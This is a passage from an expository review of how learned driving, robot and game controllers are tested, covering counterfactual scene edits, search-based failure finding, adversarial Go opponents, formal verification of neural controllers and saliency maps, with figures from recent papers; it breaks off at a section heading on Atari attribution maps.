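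One later incident had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

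This was partly a failure of human supervision, and it doesn't show that the fault from August was still present. But the car relied on a wrong remote answer and started moving while the signals were in front of it. The preliminary report doesn't explain how the software weighs a remote answer against what its own sensors detect.

Another Waymo car passed a loading school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not fully solved the problem. Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements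 and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

Waymo cars still passed school buses after the update. The update may still have removed the particular dependence that Waymo described, since a car can pass a bus for several reasons. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as aiming to identify what caused the incidents after the remedy.

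## Tests that change one thing in the scene

A single crash isn't enough to separate the effects of the features in a scene, because they were all present together. To find out whether the bicycle or the missing crosswalk caused the error by Uber's software in Tempe, a tester would have to compare versions of the scene that differ only in the bicycle or only in the crosswalk.

Such a test needs a cause, which should change the controller's action, and a nuisance, which should not. For a network that might brake for painted crossings instead of pedestrians, the pedestrian is the cause and the paint is the nuisance. The tester takes a scene with a pedestrian on a crossing, makes one copy without the pedestrian and another without the paint, and compares the planned braking in each copy with the braking in the original.

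| Controller | Pedestrian removed | Paint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes for pedestrians | Brakes less | No change |
| Brakes for crossings | No change | Brakes less |
| Crawls everywhere | No change | No change |

Testing only the paint would make the crawling controller look as good as the correct one. Testing only dangerous scenes is just as misleading, because a controller that is overcautious everywhere does well in them. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained vision-language models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. When they also trained one model to reason about what would have prevented the accident, it correctly chose to stop in 45.7% of the cases that required it, up from 21.7%. But on driving videos with no accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% without the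 extra training.

### Which way the action changed

A fall in score alone doesn't show whether a controller became more careful or less. Suppose a human driver covered 10 metres in a recording and a planner matched this exactly. If an edit makes the planner cover 7 metres, or 13, its endpoint is 3 metres from the human's either way, and a score based on that distance falls by the same amount. The tester should therefore record something with a sign, such as the planned distance or the gap left to a pedestrian. If m is that quantity, x_i is a scene and x_i′ is its edited copy, the change is

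$$\Delta_i = m(\pi(x_i)) - m(\pi(x_i')).$$

Reliance, which ignores the sign, shows that a feature matters to the controller but not whether the controller uses it correctly.

Positive and negative changes can cancel out in an average, so the tester needs both the sign and the size of the change in each scene. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem with motion forecasters, networks that use a map and a list of nearby road users to predict where a vehicle will go. Five people watched each recorded scene and marked everyone who might affect the driver of the recording car. The researchers treated a road user as relevant if at least one person had marked them, but on average 87% of road users were still irrelevant. They then deleted all the irrelevant ones.

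For one forecaster, MultiPath++, the average prediction error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, but the error fell in 43% of scenes and rose in most of the others. The average change in either direction was 0.141 metres, which is 37.5% of the original error. Across the forecasters tested, this percentage was between 25% and 38%.

Roelofs and colleagues also deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones. This changed the error by 0.051 metres, averaged over the forecasters, compared with 0.145 metres when they deleted the relevant ones. The forecasters did distinguish between the two groups. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that part of the effect of the mass deletion may have come from how empty the scenes had become, since scenes with few road users may be rare in the training data. They also found cases that look more like a shortcut. With the irrelevant cars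 gone, some predicted paths no longer followed the road, as if the forecaster had been using the cars instead of the map to find it.

### Taking the pedestrian out of the picture

A forecaster's list is easy to edit, but most driving networks take in camera images, so the tester has to edit pixels. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, did this with six publicly released driving models. They took recorded frames with a pedestrian near the car's path, cut the pedestrian out and had an image-editing network fill in the background. For the nuisance change, they darkened the original frame, tinted it blue and added noise to make it look like night. They then compared the paths each model planned for the next 2.5 seconds.

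They counted a response as avoidance only if the visible pedestrian shifted the plan by at least half a metre and increased average clearance by at least half a metre. In the main test, on 246 scenes from Singapore, most of the recorded cars were standing still, so the right plan was often to stay put. They therefore also ran each scene with the car's speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second. This gave 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the pedestrian's position. With the pedestrian visible, the models avoided the pedestrian in 15 of those cases (1.9%).

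The next table comes from a second set of frames, recorded in Boston and Singapore. A collision here means that the planned path hits the pedestrian's recorded path, even if the model never saw the pedestrian.

| Model | Planned distance (human = 1) | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian removed | Planned speed after night edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% | +37% |
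| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% | +12% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% | −8% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% | +16% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% | −0.3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% | −2% |

DiffusionDrive had few collisions whether or not the pedestrian was visible, probably because it planned to travel only half as far as a human would. It could lose this safety if further training made it plan to travel farther. SimLingo collided slightly more often when the pedestrian was visible, but it was trained in a simulator, so real photographs already differed from its training data.

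The night edit moved every model's plan further than removing the pedestrian did. On average, removal shifted the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far. The comparison is uneven, because the night edit changes the whole image and the removal changes a small part of it. Yang and colleagues also treat any response to the lighting as a fault, which is debatable, since a careful driver might well slow down at night. But three of the models planned to drive faster in the dark and pass closer to the pedestrian, which is hard to defend by any standard.

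The 1.9% avoidance rate is strong evidence that these models' plans rarely respond to a pedestrian in the way, at least in an open-loop test. It doesn't show what would happen if the car kept driving and the model received new images half a second later. Setting the speed by hand also creates an odd input, particularly for models that use several past frames, because images from a standing car are paired with a speed reading of 8 metres per second. This doesn't seem to affect the result, since the models avoided the pedestrian at the same rate, in 1 of 53 cases, at the recorded speeds.

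Before looking at the Singapore frames in the second set, Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the Boston frames, and four came true. The ranking of the models by planned distance and the finding about lighting both held in Singapore, but the exact values often didn't. The lighting result needed only 14 frames per model. Finding out whether a model responds to danger at all would take an estimated 57 to 1,326 frames, because few frames show a situation that requires a response. Even 1,326 frames is far less data than the millions of miles a road test needs.

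### What the correct reaction would be

To call a reaction wrong, the tester has to know what the right one is. Roelofs and colleagues asked people. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, used physics instead. Their method scores how plausible it is that a detected road user could affect the car's plan:

$$\rho = c \cdot \max(o, u) \cdot w.$$

Here c is the detector's confidence, o is how far the road user overlaps the lane ahead, u is an urgency that rises as a collision gets closer in time, and w is a weight for the type of road user, which can be higher for pedestrians. A car ahead in the lane, detected with a confidence of 0.9, scores about 0.9. A car parked well to the side doesn't overlap the lane and isn't on a collision course, so it scores zero whatever the detector's confidence. The method then deletes each road user in turn from the planner's internal list of detected objects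 and measures how much the plan changes. A large change for a road user with a low ρ suggests a spurious dependence.

Guo and colleagues applied this to SparseDrive, a publicly released planner, on 81 recorded frames with 4,016 detected road users. Deleting a physically relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%, which suggests that the planner mostly relies on the relevant ones. Deleting the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 4.8%, about as much as deleting an average relevant one, which they take as a sign of occasionally severe spurious reliance. But each frame had around 40 irrelevant road users, and the largest of 40 values will usually be far above their average even if the differences are mostly noise. It would be fairer to compare the most influential irrelevant road user with the most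 influential relevant one.

The physical standard also has gaps. A school bus stopped in the opposite lane with its lights flashing is outside the car's path and isn't moving, so it would score zero. A planner that correctly stopped for it would then appear to rely on a shortcut.

These tests can also be circular when they are used to judge a repair. Guo and colleagues tried to make planners more stable by hiding suspicious objects from them. If stability is then measured by deleting every object with a low ρ and seeing whether the plan changes, the repair may have already hidden exactly those objects, in which case the test deletes nothing and the planner gets a perfect score. In artificial scenes, they avoided this by inserting a new irrelevant object that the repair had not seen. On this test, their repair raised the stability of a simple planner, built to brake for mailboxes, from 0.82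 to 0.97. For SparseDrive they had only the circular measure, which rose only from 0.887 to 0.896.

### Whether the explanation matches the plan

Some driving models also answer questions in words, so a tester can ask them what would change the plan. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models a total of 7,285 questions about recorded scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Ten of the models were built for driving and three were general-purpose. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below the 45.8% expected from guessing, although answers in an unreadable format counted as wrong.

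The paper reports that the accuracy of a model's answers was uncorrelated with the accuracy of its planned paths. The published figures give a correlation of −0.1 between the share of correct answers and the path error. InternVL-3.5-8B, for example, answered 62.9% of the questions correctly but had an average path error of 7.71 metres, while Alpamayo-1.5 answered only 36.9% correctly but had an average error of 1.31 metres. With 13 models, however, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderately strong relationship in either direction is still possible.

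That correlation also uses path errors from the original scenes, where nothing had changed. In a separate test, Chembu and colleagues described a change, asked the models to plan for it, and compared the results with reference paths produced by a language model with planning tools. The correlation between correct answers and path error, calculated from the paper's table for future changes, is about 0.3. If anything, models with better answers planned slightly worse, but this correlation is also indistinguishable from zero. The change was described only in the question, while the cameras still showed the original scene, so a model that relied on its cameras would have failed.

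In the same paper, Chembu and colleagues tested the link more directly in one scene. They replaced the explanation that a model writes before planning with explanations that called for contradictory actions. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same every time, and OpenREAD's stayed the same whenever it had the camera images. The experiment shows that a plan may not depend on the explanation given for it, which a correlation across models couldn't show. But one scene isn't enough to tell how common this is.

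### Robots that reach for where the object used to be

Tests on robots have found much larger effects. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and many vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeed at over 90% of them. The test tasks differ from the training tasks only in tiny changes to where the objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. OpenVLA and π₀ failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator, and the stronger π₀.₅ did so only beyond about 0.4.

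The robots' movements reveal more about why they failed than these scores do. When the researchers asked for the salad dressing but had put a can of alphabet soup in its place, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing and put nothing there, it closed its gripper on empty air. When they moved an object, the arm went to the object's old position. These movements are strong evidence that the robots relied on a remembered location, whereas a lower success rate could equally have come from clumsy grasping.

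The instruction tests are harder to interpret. A robot told "xxx" still fetched the salad dressing, so the instruction had little influence on what it did in that scene. But nobody had taught it to refuse, and it isn't clear what it should have done. Rewording the instruction is a weak test on its own, because a robot that ignores instructions will pass it. The tester also has to ask for a different task in the same scene, and the models mostly failed when Zhou and colleagues did this.

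*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of change. Success fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes, and changes to the camera position and the robot's starting pose were among the most damaging. The models also tended to ignore the instruction. The test set has 10,030 variants, and according to *DIVA* (2026), the official rules forbid training on any of them.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model, ABot-M0, scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. It scored about 95% under changed lighting but only 61% from new starting poses and 66% from new camera positions. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus and 96.2% from new starting poses, but 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects. *RoboSeed* cautions against inferring causes from such comparisons,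 because the kinds of change differ in difficulty. Moving the camera alters nearly every pixel, so a failure there shows that the model isn't robust but doesn't identify which feature is responsible.

### Was it the edit?

An edited image may change a network's output only because it looks unnatural. The usual control is a sham edit, which applies the same operation somewhere it shouldn't matter. Yang and colleagues pasted filled-in patches onto empty road to estimate the effect of editing traces, which they put at 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

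Oh and Lee's results show how misleading a test can be without this control. They masked the object that caused the accident in one copy of each video, an irrelevant object in another, and a random piece of background in a third. One of their models changed its decision in 45.7%, 45.7% and 45.8% of cases respectively. On its own, the first figure would suggest that the model relied strongly on the object that caused the accident. People given the same test changed their decisions mainly when that object was masked. Most of the other models were about as unselective as the first.

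Testers also need to check that the edit did what they intended. Yang and colleagues ran an independent pedestrian detector on their images. It found the pedestrian in every original, in 8.5% of the images after removal and in 89.9% after the night edit. So in about one night image in ten, the night edit may have hidden the pedestrian too. When they kept only the edits that passed the check, removal still moved the plans only 0.30 to 0.64 times as far as the night edit. For DiffusionDrive, which uses random numbers when it plans, they also used the same random numbers for both images in a pair, so that chance could not produce a difference.

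No sham edit matches the real one exactly, and a change to the whole image has no obvious sham. Yang and colleagues plan to record the same street with and without a pedestrian, which would make editing unnecessary. Games are easier to alter. Freezing the opponent in Pong, for instance, left every object on the screen looking normal.

Testers can use video generators called world models to make realistic pairs, but the generators can change more than the tester intended. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on predicting what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had driven differently. The generators usually receive only the start of the recording and the new path. If another car came out of a side street later in the recording, they may leave it out, so the pair differs in traffic as well as in the path.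 In a simulator, Zhang and colleagues could rerun the same world with only the camera car's path changed. They also recovered much of what was missing by copying in evidence from the rest of the recording, though their method assumes that nobody else on the road reacts to the change.

### Features that come together, and features nobody suspects

Some features are hard to change one at a time. If two cars have stopped for a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian leaves the cars stopped for no reason. If the controller's plan stays the same, it may have failed to detect the pedestrian in the original scene, or it may be responding reasonably to the stopped cars. Removing the cars as well would help to distinguish these explanations, but the test would then change more than one thing.

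Changing one thing at a time can also miss an influence that several things share, as happened with some of the cells in Thompson's circuit. If two pedestrians are blocking the road, removing just one should not change what the controller does, so a tester could wrongly conclude that it ignores both. Testing groups of objects solves this in principle, but 50 detected objects make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Guo and colleagues leave a measure for groups to future work, and there is still no general solution.

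The hardest limitation to overcome is that somebody has to think of the feature first. Yang and colleagues tested pedestrians and lighting because they suspected these mattered. Guo and colleagues removed some of the guesswork by deleting every detected object in turn, but this covers only what the detector lists. A controller that slows down beside a particular building, or whenever the sun is low, would still pass this test. Automated search can try changes that no tester thought of, but only within the range of scenes that somebody has specified.

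## Searching for failures, and proving that none exist

In search-based testing, an algorithm rather than a person picks the test situations, looking for ones in which the controller fails. Formal verification tries to prove that no such situation exists within a stated range.

### Testing as optimisation

The tester first describes a scenario as a list of numbers s, such as the starting positions and speeds of the cars, and sets limits on each number. The limits define a set S of possible scenarios. A danger score D(π, s) measures how close controller π comes to failing in scenario s. An optimiser runs some scenarios, compares their scores and tries new ones close to the most dangerous, looking for

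$$\max_{s \in S} D(\pi, s).$$

A danger score can guide the optimiser from near misses to crashes. If the tester recorded only "crash" or "no crash", the optimiser would have no guidance until it found a crash by chance.

An optimiser that only maximises danger will find crashes that no driver could avoid, such as another car swerving across from a metre away. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, added a check against this when they tested two learned controllers on a simulated two-lane highway. A crash counts only if the other car left a safe gap when it cut in or braked. For a car following at speed v_f behind one at speed v_l, both able to brake at 5 m/s², the safe gap in metres is

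$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2 \times 5} + 0.2\,v_f + 5.$$

The first term is the difference between the two stopping distances, the second allows 0.2 seconds to react, and the third is a fixed margin. If the controller is driving at 25 m/s and another car cuts in at 20 m/s, the gap has to be at least 32.5 metres.

First, reinforcement learning trained a second network to drive the other car so that it caused crashes that passed the check. A genetic algorithm then replayed that car's recorded moves from different starting conditions. It varied 11 numbers: the position, lane, heading, speed and target lane of each car, and the choice of recording. With the same testing budget, the two methods together found 60–70% more valid failures than the second network alone. Humeniuk and colleagues found about 200 distinct failures per controller and sorted them into about 12 patterns by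 their sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking. However, the controllers were easy to make fail because they had trained for only 8,000 steps.

Plausibility matters to the people who use the results. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, reports that practitioners found the scenarios from another search method hard to interpret. They also warned that searching only for rule violations may produce unrealistic scenes.

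### Fifty tests of a parking controller

Each simulator run takes time, so *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, trained on the log of a controller's own training, to choose which scenarios to run. Given a scenario, the model predicts step by step what the controller will sense and do, and whether the episode will end in failure. The search algorithm picks the scenarios with the worst predicted outcomes and runs only those in the simulator.

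One of the controllers had to park a car without hitting other cars. A scenario consisted of 24 numbers for the target space, the car's starting position and the spaces already taken. In 50 simulator runs, the best version of the method found 14.5 new failures on average, compared with 11.2 for the best competing method and 0.5 for random scenarios. A failure counted as new if its numbers, rounded to four decimal places, didn't match those of any failure in the training log. This standard is lenient, but the failures the method found also covered more kinds of behaviour than those found by competing methods.

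Random scenarios give the better estimate of the controller's failure rate, about 1%, and the rule of three applies only to random tests. The search shows that failures exist and gives examples, but it doesn't mean that the controller fails 29% of the time.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, partly because S may leave out the situations in which the controller fails. The danger score may also not rise as the search gets closer to a failure. If a controller fails only beside one particular billboard and drives normally beside all the others, there are no near misses to follow, and the search does no better than random testing.

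### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

In a game, researchers can search for a controller's failures by training an opponent to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than human players. A player in Go captures a group of stones by surrounding it. One of these opponents led KataGo into forming a group in a closed loop, then captured it. In one game, KataGo lost a large group that a human could easily have saved.

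The opponent won without being good at Go in general. An expert player on the team who analysed its games suggested that its lack of general skill may explain some of its many mistakes. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like his struggle to judge whether looped groups are safe, and that such groups are normally very rare.

Training on such positions has since made Go programs much harder to beat with the original attack, but new opponents trained against the improved programs could still beat them.

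KataGo's results in ordinary play predicted well how it would do against ordinary opponents, but they contained almost no information about how it would handle looped groups, which such opponents hardly ever create. KataGo could therefore be exceptionally strong on average and still make a mistake that a much weaker player would avoid.

### Good averages and endless bad runs

The same can happen in far simpler tasks. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) studied controllers for two standard tasks. In one, a weak motor has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. In the other, a cart has to do the same with a pole by moving left and right.

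They compared a deep network trained by reward, a small network fitted to imitate it, and short formulas that an engineer can read. They tested each controller in the simulator used for training and in altered versions, one of which differed only in the numerical method for calculating the next position and speed. They then used an evolutionary search to look for the starting states that led to the worst runs. The table gives returns for the pendulum, where 0 is perfect. The averages are for runs of 200 steps, and the worst runs lasted 1,000 steps.

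| Controller | Average, training simulator | Worst found | Average, altered simulator | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −426 | −138 | −401 |
| Network with 10 neurons | −157 | −927 | −304 | −747 |
| Formula from earlier research | −150 | −874 | −703 | −5,391 |

In the training simulator, the formula performs as well on average as the deep network. In the altered simulator, the pendulum swings without ever settling when it starts from certain states. The formula depended on a detail of the simulator's arithmetic, the kind of dependence that Jakobi tried to remove with random variation.

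A simulation can't show that a swing lasts forever, and rounding errors might have produced a swing that isn't real. Cyranka and colleagues therefore proved that such swings exist. They looked for a cycle of states, in which each state follows from the one before and the last leads back to the first. They found an approximate cycle by computer, then applied a theorem that guarantees an exact cycle nearby if certain conditions hold. They checked those conditions with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the exact value.

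They proved that one of their own formulas has an endless cycle even in the training simulator, where it averaged −207. Their search also found a 1,000-step run in that simulator in which one of their formulas scored −9,870, the same as a pendulum would score by hanging straight down the whole time.

On the pendulum, the search found no stable endless cycles for the deep network, although the network did have some unusually bad runs. Cyranka and colleagues conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. Their averages support this, but they compared only a few controllers, which also differed in how they were trained. The cart-pole results were less consistent. In one altered simulator, the worst run of a 25-neuron network had a penalty of about 2.7 million, compared with 41,000 for a formula. The search ignored the rule that ends a run when the cart leaves its track. The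 results do at least show that a controller simple enough to read isn't necessarily robust.

### Accurate networks that lose control

Low error on held-out data doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) trained networks to control a simplified model of fluid flow that is described by 64 numbers and is unstable without control. The networks learned from the actions of a solver that computes the best control, so the training was a form of behavioural cloning with a near-perfect expert.

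They measured each network's error on 66,060 held-out points, then ran it from 100 starting states at the edge of the region covered by the training data. They counted a network as unstable if any run failed to settle at the target. More accurate networks were more often stable, but some very accurate ones still failed. In one run, the system followed the ideal path closely for about 15 time units and then went out of control.

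A one-dimensional example shows how a small error can prevent a system from settling. Suppose a state x follows dx/dt = x + u, where u is the control, so that without control x drifts away from its target of 0. The expert uses u = −2x, which gives dx/dt = −x, and the state returns to 0. A network copies the expert exactly except when x is within 0.01 of the target, where it outputs −0.9x. Its error is never more than 0.011, but close to the target dx/dt is now 0.1x, so the state moves away from 0.

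Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues show that a small enough error everywhere in a region keeps the state near the target. A test measures the error only at the points it samples, so the largest error in the region may be higher. Their remedy was to combine the network N with a standard linear controller. Leaving out the limits on the size of the action, one of their two designs is

$$u(x) = u^* - K(x - x^*) + N(x) - N(x^*),$$

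where x* is the target, u* is the action that holds the system there, and K is the linear controller's gain. The network's contribution is exactly zero at the target, and the linear part is reliable nearby. Every network with either of the two designs passed the stability test, including those with low accuracy. The failures had nothing to do with a spurious cue, and the remedy did not depend on finding one.

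### How a proof about a network works

Formal verification needs a region of inputs and a property that should hold throughout it, such as "never accelerate when the car ahead is closer than 20 metres". The verifier calculates bounds on every unit in the network instead of testing single inputs.

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units. The first unit outputs x. The second outputs x − 0.5 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output y is the first minus the second, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.8. Over the whole region, the first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1. This bound is too loose, because it combines the largest value of one unit with the smallest value of the other, and these occur at different inputs. The verifier therefore splits the region:

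| Input range | First unit | Second unit | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The three parts cover every input, and y stays below 0.8 in each, which completes the proof. But the number of parts can grow enormously with the number of units and inputs.

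This proves something about single decisions, but a controller makes thousands in a row. For safety over a whole drive, the usual tool is an invariant, a set of states I that contains every permitted starting state and no crashes, and that the system never leaves. If F(x, a) is the state that follows x after action a, the last condition is

$$x \in I \;\Rightarrow\; F(x, \pi(x)) \in I.$$

Suppose a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a new speed v towards it every T seconds. Its next distance is p − Tv, and the invariant is p ≥ 0. The robot never hits the wall if the network's chosen speed satisfies Tv ≤ p at every distance. A network verifier can check this condition because it involves a single decision rather than an endless sequence of them.

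Researchers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system also reaches its target. This is a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always falling. In the one-dimensional example, V = x² works for the expert because its rate of change is −2x². With the faulty network, V rises near the target at a rate of +0.2x², so an attempted proof would fail exactly where the network is wrong.

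### Aircraft and highway driving

Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft is a standard test of these methods. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, describe a set of networks that advise pilots on when to climb or descend, to keep aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The current advice determines which network is in use. Earlier work had proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe, but the full set is unsafe. The two proofs don't guarantee safety once the advice changes and another network takes over.

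Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, examined a network that drives on a simulated highway. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulations. They then asked a verifier whether the network always keeps the car in an invariant that they had proved safe:

$$x_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2B_{\min}} + L \;\le\; x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B_{\max}}.$$

Here x_e and v_e are the position and speed of the network's car, x_o and v_o are those of the car ahead, and L is the separation they must keep. B_min is the braking guaranteed to be available to the network's car, and B_max is the hardest braking of the car ahead. The condition means that if both cars brake to a stop, the one behind stops in time.

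After 3.6 hours, the verifier returned 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network broke the rule. Sampling from them produced 538 actual crashes. The network had a clean record in the original simulator, where the other cars followed a model designed for studying congestion and rarely or never braked. When Prebet and colleagues made those cars brake more, the network crashed in 99.6% of simulations.

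They trained a second network with sudden braking, and it had no crashes in 1,000 simulations of the new kind. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of possible failure, and thousands of the runs sampled from them crashed. In a few of these cases, the car crashed even if it braked at once, which the proof had ruled out. The proof assumes continuous motion, but the simulator moves the cars in small jumps, and the size of the jumps can affect whether two cars touch. Prebet and colleagues conclude that this simulator, highway-env, isn't a reliable basis for training safe controllers. Humeniuk and colleagues used the same simulator, and their controllers had also trained among cars driven by the congestion model, so some of their failures may have the same cause.

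Neither network followed the proven rule, but Prebet and colleagues also used it as a guard that blocked the first network's unsafe actions during the drive. With the guard, there were no crashes in 1,000 simulations, whether or not the other cars braked.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real chips round the results. Teuber and colleagues use the robot and the wall to show why this matters. If the robot is touching the wall and can only stand still or move forwards, the slightest upward error in its speed causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't solve this, because repeated errors can still carry it into the wall. The robot has to be able to back away, and its rule has to allow for a speed error of up to δ: T(v + δ) ≤ p.

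An existing proof for a cruise-control network had a similar weakness, because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues changed the rule and proved the network safe for errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration command. They also proved the two aircraft networks safe with a small error in their outputs. Finally, they generated versions of the networks for real chips, with guaranteed limits on the rounding error.

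### What current proofs can handle

| System | Network | Assumptions | Result and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, first network | 2 layers of 256 units | Two cars | Unsafe, 3.6 hours |
| Highway, second network | 2 layers of 16 units | Two to five cars ahead, equal braking limits | Unsafe, 1.9 hours |
| Cruise control | 256 units | One car ahead, limited error in acceleration | Safe, 9 minutes |
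| Aircraft advice, two networks | 6 layers of 45 units each | Limited error in outputs | Safe, 19 and 27 minutes |

These networks are tiny compared with a vision-language-action model, and receive a few measurements, such as distance and speed, instead of camera images. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, note that exact verification is difficult to extend to deeper networks and systems with many variables. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, prove that checking a common type of Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) enlarges the region a proof covers for a vehicle following a path, but leaves systems with more dimensions to future work.

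Researchers sometimes simplify the physics to make a proof possible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a stability problem about a drone that moves in two dimensions. A small network trained to imitate the drone's physics replaces the real equations, so that the verifiers only have to handle ReLU units. A successful proof therefore applies to the drone only as far as the network imitates its physics accurately.

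For networks that take camera images, specifying what to prove is a harder problem than network size. To prove that a network brakes for every pedestrian, somebody would have to define mathematically which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. We have no such definition, which is largely why we train networks to recognise pedestrians.

### From a failure to a feature

A crash found by search doesn't show which features a controller uses, and neither does a completed proof. The first highway network crashed when the car ahead braked. The network may have ignored that car's speed, or reacted too late because it never had to brake hard in training. Testing it on pairs of scenes that differ only in the speed of the car ahead would help to distinguish these explanations.

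A controller that has been proven safe can also still rely on a spurious feature, if that feature does no harm under the proof's assumptions. The cruise-control proof doesn't apply on ice, where the car can't brake as hard as the proof requires.

In principle, a verifier could check reliance directly. The property would be that changing feature j never changes the action by more than ε anywhere in region X:

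$$d\big(\pi(x),\ \pi(x^{\,j \to v})\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every allowed } v.$$

This is stricter than average reliance, but it's practical only for small networks where the feature is an input or a simple function of the inputs.

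## Maps of which inputs matter, and how they can mislead

Testers have to suspect that a controller relies on a feature before they can change that feature and watch the effect. Many researchers find candidate features using attribution maps, also called saliency maps or heatmaps, which colour the parts of an input that supposedly account for the output.

### Two ways to make a map

One way is to calculate a gradient. Let S(x) be the output of interest, such as the score a network gives to "horse" or to braking. Pixel i then gets the value

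$$E_i(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which is how fast the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. A single backward calculation through the network gives the values for all pixels. In the two-cue model with k = 3, the gradients are 0.1 for the real cause and 0.3 for the accompanying cue. Multiplying each by its input gives 10% and 90% of the output, the true shares.

Gradients can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a network's braking is min(1, 2p), where p is the strength of its pedestrian signal. At p = 0.9 the brakes are fully on and the gradient is zero, although the pedestrian is the only reason for braking. Integrated gradients, a variant, averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one and multiplies by the difference between the two inputs. Here the gradient is 2 from p = 0 to 0.5 and 0 from there to 0.9, so the result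 is 2 × 0.5 = 1, meaning that all of the braking is attributed to the pedestrian signal.

The other way is to spoil one patch of the image at a time and see how much the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this by blurring. If A is a blurred copy of the frame x, and M is a mask that is close to 1 near position (i, j) and fades to 0 away from it, the altered frame is

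$$x' = x \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M.$$

With z(x) for the scores the controller gives to the possible moves, the importance of position (i, j) is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert^2.$$

If blurring the ball changes the scores for up, stay and down from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 2), the importance is 1, and the preferred move flips from up to down. But a change from (2, 0, 1) to (3, 1, 2) gives an importance of 1.5, even though adding the same amount to every score leaves the probability of each move unchanged. So a bright patch on the map doesn't always mean that blurring there changes the action.

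Both calculations resemble reliance, except that they change pixels instead of features.

### What researchers saw in maps of Atari players

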